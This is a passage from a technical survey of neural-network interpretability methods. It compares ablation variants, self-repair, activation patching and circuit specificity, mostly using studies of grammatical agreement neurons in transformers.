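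To isolate the effect of deletion, Li and Janson replace the neuron's value with $a^*$, the constant that does the least damage. If $g(a)$ is the average loss with the neuron held at $a$, zero ablation has a loss of $g(0)$, mean ablation has a loss of $g$ at the mean, and resampling has the average of $g$ over the values drawn. None of these can be lower than $g(a^*)$, because $a^*$ minimises $g$. Since $a^*$ contains no more information about the current input than the other replacements do, Li and Janson attribute any extra damage to spoofing, which means inserting a misleading value. On this reasoning, 0.11 of the 2.92 in the zero row comes from losing the subject's number, and the remaining 2.81 comes from spoofing.

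Li and Janson's main comparison used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should continue with "John". They ablated each attention head and each MLP layer separately and measured the loss. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. They consider counterfactual ablation perhaps the best of the earlier measures because it keeps most of the sentence's information.

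| Ablation | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this loss (median) | Rank correlation with the counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

If we accept their reasoning, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component comes from the inserted zero. For finding important components, the rankings matter more than the sizes of the effects, because a method that exaggerated every effect by the same factor would still put them in the right order. Zeroing also produces the worst rankings. The differences between methods could be smaller for single neurons, because the search can adjust only one value for a neuron, but many for these components, which output whole vectors.

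Li and Janson acknowledge that, because the search looks for the constant that does the least harm, it may find one that activates a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. The loss would then be low even though the model normally relies on the ablated component. They reply that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because they would waste capacity.

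That reply is less convincing for subject-verb agreement. In the LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues, ten units tracked the last noun, and removing any one of them didn't make the model choose the wrong verb form in simple sentences. Those units weren't dormant, but they show that redundancy is common enough to affect the results. A low loss under optimal ablation is good evidence that the model can manage without a component's information, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use that information when it is available.

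Li and Janson also acknowledge that some components have no neutral value. If every value a neuron can take is strong evidence for something, even the best constant will give later layers misleading information on some inputs. One could train the model with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, so that later layers learn to treat zero as missing information. But they point out that dropout encourages the model to spread the same work over many components, which makes each one look less important.

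### When the choice changes the conclusion

Zero and mean ablation differ most for activations that are large on every input. In an extreme case, Sun and colleagues found that setting the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero nearly halved the model's accuracy, while setting them to their means had almost no effect.

The choice of ablation method can also change how well a circuit appears to explain a behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how closely the model's output still matches the original. Li and Janson tested two circuits that other researchers had identified by hand in GPT-2 small. One completes sentences with the right name, and the other completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits they found of the same size had losses 29% lower for names and 42% lower for years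 than the hand-built ones. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the hand-built ones had losses 84–85% lower for names and 70–84% lower for years.

The hand-built circuits therefore look close to the best possible under optimal ablation, but far from it under the alternatives. Li and Janson treat this as evidence for their method, assuming that the hand-built circuits contain the important components. The objection about unused mechanisms also applies here, perhaps more strongly, because the search fits constants for many components at once.

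In another experiment, random noise made a fact look more spread out across the model's layers than an optimal constant did. Li and Janson gave the larger GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and hid the subject by altering its input vectors. They then restored the normal attention outputs at the last token, in groups of five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the lost probability of "Paris" came back. When they hid the subject with noise, the best group recovered 20.2%, and the groups centred on layers 15 to 23 averaged 7.0%. When they used the constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, and the groups centred on layers 15 to 23 averaged 1.7%.

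### Two neurons for the number of a determiner

Studies of grammar in transformers have mostly used zero ablation. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned the claim that models store facts in a few MLP neurons. They used the methods behind that claim to look for neurons responsible for grammar. They defined neurons as we do here, as MLP activations before the down-projection. Their test sentences came from BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. In their main test, BERT had to choose a determiner to match a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses" rather than "Carl cures that horses".

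They scored each neuron by increasing its activation from zero to its normal value and adding up the resulting changes in the probability of the correct determiner. If $p(a)$ is that probability with the neuron at $a$, the score is

$$\alpha_j = h_j \int_0^1 p'(\gamma h_j)\, d\gamma = p(h_j) - p(0)$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The score therefore equals the fall in probability that zeroing the neuron would cause, even though it uses gradients.

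Neuron 1094 in the tenth of BERT's twelve layers was among the top neurons for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and neuron 2096 in the eleventh layer was among them for most nouns paired with "this" or "that". Neither was a top neuron for determiners of the opposite number. Zeroing neuron 1094 made all the plural modifiers tested less probable, including words such as "two" and "several" that were not used in the search. It made most singular modifiers more probable and had a limited effect on words like "the" and "some". Zeroing neuron 2096 had a similar but weaker effect in the opposite direction.

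These changes rarely altered BERT's choice. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the main set of sentences and by 2.0 to 2.7 points on three related sets. Zeroing unit 988 in the LSTM lowered accuracy by 33 points on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets". Niu and colleagues conclude that the two neurons concentrate information about grammatical number but that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

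They also found that zeroing the plural neuron made "scattered" less probable, although phrases like "scattered rioting" are grammatical. They take this as a sign that the neurons track which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. But the result doesn't distinguish the two explanations. "Scattered" usually comes before plural nouns, so a model with less evidence of a plural noun should make the word less probable whether or not it also follows the rule.

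The comparison with neutral words suggests that the effect is specific to number, but zeroing doesn't show whether BERT depends on how neurons 1094 and 2096 vary with the noun or only on their usual level. The invented neuron K from earlier had the same activation in every sentence, yet this scoring method would have labelled it a singular neuron because zeroing it made the singular verb less probable everywhere. Holding neurons 1094 and 2096 at their means would distinguish between the two possibilities.

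The count of two neurons is also specific to this test. When BERT had to choose a noun to match the determiner, the same method selected more than 20 neurons for each grammatical number. In LLaMA-2 7B, it selected seven for the singular and ten for the plural.

### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

A verb agrees with its subject, a determiner such as "these" agrees with its noun, and a pronoun such as "themselves" agrees with the noun it refers to. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) asked whether models use the same units for all three kinds of agreement. They released the study as a preprint in December 2025 and published it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. It covers seven models, from GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to Mistral-7B (7.2 billion).

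Their units are residual stream coordinates, counted separately at the output of each layer. Zeroing such a unit removes everything that earlier layers have added to that coordinate, so it affects much more than one neuron's term. For each of the 67 phenomena in BLiMP, they compared the absolute activations at the last token of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then selected the 1% of units with the largest $t$-statistic for being more active on the grammatical ones, or 675 to 1,310 units per model. This ranking is correlational, and it is based on whether a sentence is grammatical rather than whether its subject is singular.

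The units were selected on half of the sentence pairs, and the effect of zeroing them was tested on the other half. Averaged over all phenomena and models, accuracy fell by 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 points for the same number of randomly chosen units over four draws. The drop varied widely between models: 20.91 points in Gemma-3-4B, 12.72 in Mistral-7B, between 3.92 and 5.54 in four others, and only 0.76 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B.

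The comparison with random units depends heavily on how many units they ablated and what they used as a replacement:

| Share of units ablated | Replacement | Fall in accuracy, selected units | Fall in accuracy, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 1% | Mean | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |

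When 1% of units are zero-ablated, ablating the selected units does more than four times as much damage as ablating random ones, but with mean ablation the difference is only about a third. Kryvosheieva and colleagues report the second result as a confirmation of the first. It also shows more damage from ablating the selected units, but it is much weaker evidence that they are special to grammar.

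It's also unclear whether the paper used mean ablation in the usual sense, with a separate mean for each unit. It describes a mean "over the activations of all units in all layers", which could be a single value for all of them. If so, many units received a replacement far from their own average, and using separate means could give a different result. In five models the means were close to zero, and the effects of the two ablations on different phenomena had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. The extra damage from random units therefore probably came mainly from the other two models, GPT2-XL and Gemma-3-4B.

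When Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the selection on two halves of the data, the two sets for a phenomenon shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with about 1% by chance. But ablation did not have significantly larger effects for phenomena with greater overlap.

They measured how many units the different phenomena shared. On average, tests of determiner agreement shared 68.91% of their units with each other, tests of verb agreement shared 40.29%, and tests of agreement for words like "themselves" shared 23.10%. Different kinds of agreement shared between 15.26% and 23.17% of their units, while agreement shared only 5.72% to 8.23% with other phenomena, such as ellipsis. The pattern was similar in Russian and Chinese. In Gemma-3-4B, agreement phenomena in English shared 9.99% of their units with those in Russian and 2.22% with those in Chinese.

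This is good evidence that different kinds of agreement activate some of the same units, but one of their controls suggests that part of the overlap may have little to do with agreement. They replaced a noun or a verb in grammatical sentences with another word of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The overlap between the units that responded to this change and the agreement units was 13.33%, not far below the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement, 15.26%.

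The overlap also doesn't show that the models use the shared units for more than one kind of agreement, because the ablations tested each set of units only on the phenomenon used to select it. A direct test would be to zero the units selected for determiners and measure how often the model then chooses the wrong verb. Kryvosheieva and colleagues call their analyses primarily correlational and say that further interventions are needed to determine the role of the shared units.

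### Grammar units in bilingual models

In the preprint *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used a similar selection method but ablated smaller parts of the model. They trained each 12-layer GPT-2 model on one of 15 first languages and on English as a second language, introducing English at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of the 64,000 steps. They examined the activations inside each MLP, which are neurons in our sense, and units inside each attention block, rather than residual stream coordinates. They selected the top 5% in each place, or 3,223 units per model.

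Zeroing these units lowered accuracy on BLiMP by about 3 points, compared with less than 1 point for random units over five draws. Attention units mattered slightly more than MLP neurons. These figures are averages over all of BLiMP's categories, so we can't tell from them how much of the damage was to agreement.

Issam and colleagues also zeroed residual stream coordinates, as in the study of agreement types. Zeroing the selected coordinates did hardly more damage than zeroing random ones. They used much smaller models than Kryvosheieva and colleagues and selected a larger share of units. Even so, the result suggests that zeroing many residual stream coordinates may disrupt a model too broadly to single out grammar.

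When they put a translation of the grammatical sentence, in the model's first language, before the English one, zeroing the selected coordinates now lowered the score by nearly 5 points. Issam and colleagues attribute this to limited self-repair, because with the translation present the selected units were mostly in the last layers, which left few later layers to compensate for the damage. When English was introduced last in training, the translation also increased the effect of ablating attention units, more so for first languages whose syntax is close to English (a rank correlation of −0.73 with syntactic distance). MLP neurons showed no significant relationship of this kind.

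The units selected with the translation present were mostly different from those selected without it. Issam and colleagues compared units that appeared in both selections with an equal number that appeared only with the translation. Both groups had passed the same correlational test on the same kind of input, but zeroing the units that appeared in both selections lowered accuracy by more than twice as much as zeroing the others.

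## When does ablation mislead?

Ablating a neuron can leave the output unchanged even though the model uses that neuron. It can also damage the model's grammar even though the neuron has no special role in grammar.

### When either unit is enough

Suppose neurons P and Q both have the value 1 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one, and the logit difference depends on them like this:

$$\mathrm{LD} = 2\,\mathrm{clip}(h_P + h_Q)$$

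The clip function limits its input to the range from −1 to 1. If the two kinds of subject are equally common, each neuron's mean is also zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation give the same result here.

| Intervention | LD, singular subject | LD, plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 |
| P set to zero | 2 | −2 |
| Q set to zero | 2 | −2 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 |

Either neuron alone is enough to produce the full preference, so only ablating both removes it. Ablating one leaves the logit difference exactly the same, so a more sensitive measure wouldn't help. This differs from the earlier example of ten neurons that each added 1 to a score for gender, where removing one would have lowered the score.

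Testing every pair of neurons would reveal the problem, but pythia-1b has 131,072 MLP neurons and so about 8.6 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Researchers therefore need a way to choose which neurons to ablate together, and correlation can help. Lakretz and colleagues found their ten short-range LSTM units by their similar activity, and simple agreement was damaged only when the units were ablated as a group. Another option is to set P to the value it would have after the other kind of subject. If we set P to −1 after a singular subject, the sum is 0 and the preference disappears, even though Q is intact.

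### Self-repair

Q does the same thing whether or not P is there. In transformers, later components may also change their activations after an ablation and offset part of the damage, which is called self-repair.

To measure it, we need to know how much damage to expect. The final residual stream is the sum of everything the components have added to it, so each component's own term makes a direct contribution to a word's logit, called its direct effect. If nothing else changed, ablating a component would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between what happens and this expectation:

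$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If removing a component with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues reported the first case, in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple, in which attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated these heads, some later heads, called backup name movers, copied the name instead. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, so backup is not their only function.

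Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused self-repair, since it might teach a model to keep backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that had been trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer at the last token with its output on other prompts. Dropout therefore can't be necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

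In the examples, after the ablation, one later attention layer raised the logit of the model's top-ranked word more than before, and some late MLP layers that had been lowering that logit lowered it less. At the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was roughly proportional to the direct effect removed.

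McGrath and colleagues distinguish the two responses with a toy model. A component $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and the output is $y = x + f(x, u)$:

- With erasure, $f = -x$. A later component always cancels $x$, so $y$ is always 0.
- With a backup, $f = 0$ as long as $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise. The output $y$ is always $u$.

Setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged in both cases. This result is accurate for erasure, where $x$ never had a net effect on the output, but misleading when there is a backup, because $x$ supplied the whole output until we removed it.

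### Two partial explanations

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text in several families of models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and focused on the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, removing the head even made the model more confident in the correct word.

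Part of the effect comes from normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the scale falls to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. If no later component responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

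Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the scale ratio is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. This is less than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has taken over its function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they describe this figure as a rough guide.

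The contribution should be smaller in agreement studies that use the logit difference. The model divides the scores for "greets" and "greet" by the same scale, so the equation also holds for the logit difference. With a difference of 2 instead of a logit of 15, the first term is only 0.04. A change of scale also can't change which verb has the higher score.

The other explanation for self-repair is erasure by individual neurons. If an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron that depends on it subtracts $0.7x$, their net contribution is $0.3x$. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often accounted for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.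 But the neurons involved changed with the text. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

### Was the compensation already there?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, an October 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, argues that the components that seem to step in after an ablation were already opposing the ablated one, and that they oppose it less as its signal weakens. This extends the idea of erasure to cases that looked like backups.

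To test this, we need to remove a signal gradually. Take a neuron with activation $a(x)$ on one input and $a(x')$ on its partner, which has the opposite value of the feature. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Fixing the neuron at a value $v$ then gives it a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 is the normal value, −1 is the partner's value, and 0 is the midpoint, where the difference between the two inputs is gone.

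The invented neuron from the last section has an activation of 3 for singular subjects and 4 for plural ones. Setting it to its mean of 3.5 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 7 on singular sentences, which makes the number signal seven times as strong, and −7 on plural ones, which reverses the signal at seven times its strength. Zeroing therefore produces a strong singular signal in every sentence instead of removing the number signal, which is why it made the model strongly prefer "greets" throughout.

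Ahmad and colleagues asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for 52.7% to 56.6% of the model's preference for the correct answer. They then varied the dose to the core and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to that preference. A direction is a fixed vector that the model adds to the residual stream in varying amounts, such as a neuron's output vector. They measured a direction's contribution by setting its activation to the value it had on the partner statement under the same dose and recording how far the preference fell.

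The preprint claims that the contribution $E_r$ of a direction $r$ follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the direction is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. If the slope is positive, it is a relay, which passes the signal on. A counterweight with $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.7$ would contribute −0.5 in the intact model, −0.15 at half the normal dose and 0.2 at a dose of 0. A backup that switched on only after most of the signal had gone could make the same contributions in the intact model and at a dose of 0, but it would still contribute −0.5 at half the dose. Comparing only the intact model with a dose of 0 therefore can't distinguish the two.

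Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the range over which a direction's contribution varied, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. They also tested heads from the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

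This is good evidence that many directions respond gradually and were active before the intervention. The count of 68 is weaker evidence that the response follows a straight line, because a curve can also have a nonzero slope. The half-dose tests give more direct evidence about the shape, although Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well. They also claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1, because the response levels off as the signal is reversed further. Zero ablation can fall far outside that range, as it does in our example, so the law may not describe many published experiments.

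The evidence for this result is also narrow. The main experiments cover one task and one token position, and no experiment tested grammatical agreement. The 81 directions were those whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among them is weak evidence about other directions.

The two accounts agree about erasure, since a neuron that always subtracts $0.7x$ is a counterweight, but they differ on whether anything else is needed. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far below the earlier figure of about 30% from Rushing and Nanda. The figures could both be correct because they measure different things. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with an unrelated one, measured the logit of one word, and expressed the result as a share of the head's direct effect. Ahmad and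 colleagues moved a neuron towards its value on a closely matched input, which need not make the residual stream smaller, and measured a difference between two groups of words. Both of these choices should reduce the role of normalisation.

Uneven doses could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed, because replacing a head's output with one from random text removes a different amount of signal each time. Confirming this would require repeating their experiment with controlled doses.

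Ablating a neuron that follows grammatical number can have little effect even when the neuron matters, because other components may take over its role once it is removed. But if other components were already cancelling most of the neuron's contribution before the ablation, the small effect accurately measures how much the output normally depends on that neuron. Varying the strength of the ablation and recording how later components respond would help to distinguish the two cases.

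### Putting the zero in the wrong place

An ablation can also produce a convincing result about the wrong thing, sometimes because of a programming error. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in an existing program that ablated attention heads in GPT-2 small.

Each attention block in this model has 12 heads. The block places their outputs side by side in one vector, then multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. Removing a head requires setting its part of the vector to zero before this multiplication. The program set those coordinates to zero after the multiplication, when every coordinate already contained contributions from several heads.

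Suppose a block has two heads with outputs 3 and 5, and the matrix produces their sum and difference, (8, −2). Removing the first head should give (5, −5). Setting the first coordinate of the final output to zero gives (0, −2) instead, which keeps the first head's contribution to the difference and loses the second head's contribution to the sum.

Huang compared the two versions on all 144 heads. The model had to continue a repeated four-word sequence, producing "w4" after "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3". The effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty version still ranked some heads above others, so nothing in its results would have revealed the mistake.

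The same error can occur with neurons. If the target is an activation before the down-projection, setting a coordinate of the MLP's output to zero instead removes a mixture of contributions from the whole layer. A simple check is to confirm that the program changes the intended activation and no others at the same point.

### Floors, selection and general damage

Even a correct ablation may damage the model generally. To show that a neuron or head is specific to agreement, researchers need to compare the damage with the effect on another task, and the model must do well enough on that task for its performance to have room to drop.

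In Huang's audit, GPT-2 small continued repeated sequences correctly 99.5% of the time but scored 0.0% on simple addition. No ablation could lower its accuracy on addition, so any head whose ablation harmed copying would have appeared specific to copying. Accuracy near 100% can also hide a loss of confidence, so Huang measured the log probability of the correct answer instead, which can fall in both tasks.

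That solves the measurement problem, but the average log probability on addition was only −7.44, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.06%. Ablation can't damage an ability to add that the model doesn't have, so changes in the log probability may reflect something else, such as how much probability the model assigns to any number after an equals sign. A control task that the model can perform would be better.

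Ablation can also mislead when we pick the neuron with the largest measured effect and report that effect from the same data. If 1,000 neurons have no effect and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the largest measured effect will average about 3.2 points. That neuron will look important, but its expected measured effect on new data is zero.

Huang avoided this by choosing the five most important heads on 100 sequences and testing them on another 100. The heads ranked almost the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On the new sequences, ablating one of the chosen heads lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an average effect as the chosen heads.

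The comparison within layers is useful because four of the five heads were in the first two layers. If ablating early heads tends to do more damage than ablating later ones, these five could appear more important than heads chosen from the whole model simply because most of them are early.

These heads clearly mattered more for copying than most heads do, but the evidence that they were specific to copying was much weaker. Ablating them harmed copying by 0.139 more than it harmed addition, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples, the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. The chosen heads passed this test in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, but for GPT-2 small we can't rule out that the chosen heads matter for many tasks.

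### Separating grammar from general damage

When most neurons do very little, ablating a random set barely affects the model, which makes it a weak control. Ablating a more harmful set will lower scores further on almost any test, including grammar tests, even if that set has no special role in grammar. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* adds a second control that does as much general damage as ablating the neurons under study.

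The study ranked neurons by how much the distribution of their values before the nonlinear function differs from a bell curve. It partially ablated the top 1% in each layer by preventing them from taking negative values. It measured general damage by perplexity, which rises as the model gives lower probability to the words of an ordinary text. For the matched control, the researchers applied the same restriction to the lowest-ranked neurons, adding more until perplexity had risen by the same amount. This took 20% to 50% of the neurons in each layer, depending on the model.

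They then compared the two groups on grammar and on other abilities. Like BLiMP, TSE consists of minimal pairs, but it focuses on verb agreement, words like "themselves", and words like "ever" that usually need a negation. Random guessing would score 50% on both tests. The last row for each model is our average of the study's scores on eight multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

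| Model and test | Unchanged | Top 1% restricted | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TSE | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BLiMP | 81.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other tests | 73.8% | 69.9% | 63.3% |
| Mistral 7B, TSE | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% |
| Mistral 7B, BLiMP | 83.3% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B, other tests | 73.2% | 72.3% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, TSE | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |
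| Qwen3 8B, BLiMP | 82.5% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, other tests | 74.9% | 72.9% | 73.2% |

In Llama and Mistral, restricting the selected neurons did more damage to grammar than restricting the control neurons, but restricting the control neurons did more damage on the other tests. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is much stronger evidence that the selected neurons matter specifically for grammar than a fall in grammar scores alone. If they were more important for everything, restricting them should have done more damage on the other tests as well. Restricting the control neurons should also have disrupted grammar if grammar were just easier to disrupt. Restricting a random 1% of neurons in each layer changed the grammar scores by no more than 0.3 points.

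The result for Qwen is less clear. Ablating the selected neurons still hurt grammar more than the control ablation did, but it also hurt performance on the other tests slightly more, so the result shows only half of the dissociation. In the other two models, the size of the effect also depends on the grammar test. TSE scores fell by about 30 points, almost to chance, while BLiMP scores fell by only 4 to 5.

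The study avoids one form of selection bias because its ranking uses no grammatical labels or test scores. But it shows that a group of neurons matters for several kinds of grammar, and doesn't identify neurons for verb agreement in particular. When the researchers restricted four layers of Llama at a time, the early layers mattered most, and BLiMP errors increased most for verb agreement and for sentences with omitted words.

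Another of its findings shows how an intervention can create part of the pattern it appears to reveal. In Llama, the intervention did the most damage in layers where the selected neurons often separated similar inputs by giving them different negative values. But setting negative values to zero erases exactly those differences, so the researchers treat the correlation as only suggestive.

### How necessary and how specific are circuits?

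In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made similar comparisons for circuits in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition, logic, name completion and science questions. For each input, they used a gradient-based estimate to find the 10% of units that contributed most to the correct answer. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of its inputs. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers, and another from individual MLP neurons.

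They define necessity as the extra damage from ablating the circuit, compared with ablating the same number of random units from outside it, as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random units} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

If normal accuracy is 80%, and it falls to 70% without the random units and 30% without the circuit, necessity is (70 − 30)/80 = 0.5. To measure specificity, they compared the damage a task suffers from losing its own circuit with the average damage from losing each of the other tasks' circuits. The difference between the two is the specificity gap. These are the averages over all models and tasks, for two ways of estimating each unit's contribution, EAP-IG and RelP:

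| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The first row shows that a circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Removing a task's circuit hurt performance on that task far more than removing random units did, but removing another task's circuit hurt it almost as much. The circuits shared many MLP layers, which the models apparently need for many kinds of tasks. A researcher who studied only one task could easily have mistaken those layers for a mechanism specific to it.

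Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, under both zero and mean ablation. This consistency is reassuring because in Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study of agreement units, changing the replacement value removed most of the difference between selected and random units. In the circuit study, however, the random units came from any layer, so part of the measured necessity may reflect which layers the circuits occupy. The specificity gap is less open to this objection because it compares circuits selected by the same method, although circuits for different tasks may still occupy different layers.

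The selected neurons varied from one input to the next. With EAP-IG, a task's circuit typically contained only 3.9% of the neurons selected for an individual input, compared with 88.6% of the heads and MLP layers. This variation can produce another false negative. Ablating the neurons shared across the name-completion prompts left accuracy on that task unchanged, which might suggest that the model doesn't need them, or that the important neurons vary between prompts.

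Another experiment, using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons in Gemma-2-2B, supports the second explanation. Ablating the 256 features shared across prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the top 10% of features for each prompt separately lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less probable. But this removed roughly four to twelve times as many features, and Li and Subramani chose them using the same prompts they used to measure the damage. Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen active features on each prompt would show how much of the drop was due to the choice of features.

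## How does activation patching work, and what has it shown about agreement?

Activation patching replaces a neuron's value on the current sentence with its value on another sentence, which differs in the feature under study and ideally in nothing else. Ablation instead uses a value unrelated to the current sentence. If patching shifts the model's preference towards the other sentence's verb, the neuron carries some of the information about that feature that the model uses in its prediction.

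### The procedure

We can test a neuron on the minimal pair "the boy near the cars" and "the boys near the cars" like this:

1. Run the model on "the boy near the cars" (the clean run). Store the activations and record the logit difference between "greets" and "greet".
2. Run the model on "the boys near the cars" (the corrupted run) and record its logit difference.
3. Start a third run, again on "the boys near the cars". At one token position, such as the subject, replace the neuron's activation with the value stored from the same position in the clean run.
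4. Recompute everything that depends on the neuron and leave everything else as it was.
5. Compare the new logit difference with that of the corrupted run.

Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe this sequence of three runs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The two sentences need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs because the result from one pair might depend on something peculiar to the word "boy". *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses pairs such as "The song the ministers admire" and "The songs the ministers admire". It adds up the probabilities of about 1,100 singular and plural verb pairs instead of relying on one verb.

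Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and −0.5 in the patched run. To compare neurons and sentences, we divide the change by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$e_{\text{restore}} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{-0.5 - (-2.0)}{3.0 - (-2.0)} = 0.3$$

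A score of 0 means patching changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the full preference for "greets". A negative score means the neuron's clean value shifts the model toward the wrong verb. Here, patching the neuron closes 30% of the gap, although the model still assigns a higher probability to "greet".

### Restoring and inserting

We can also patch in the other direction. We run the model on "the boy near the cars" and insert the neuron's value from "the boys near the cars". If the logit difference falls from 3.0 to 2.0, the normalised effect is

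$$e_{\text{insert}} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{3.0 - 2.0}{5.0} = 0.2$$

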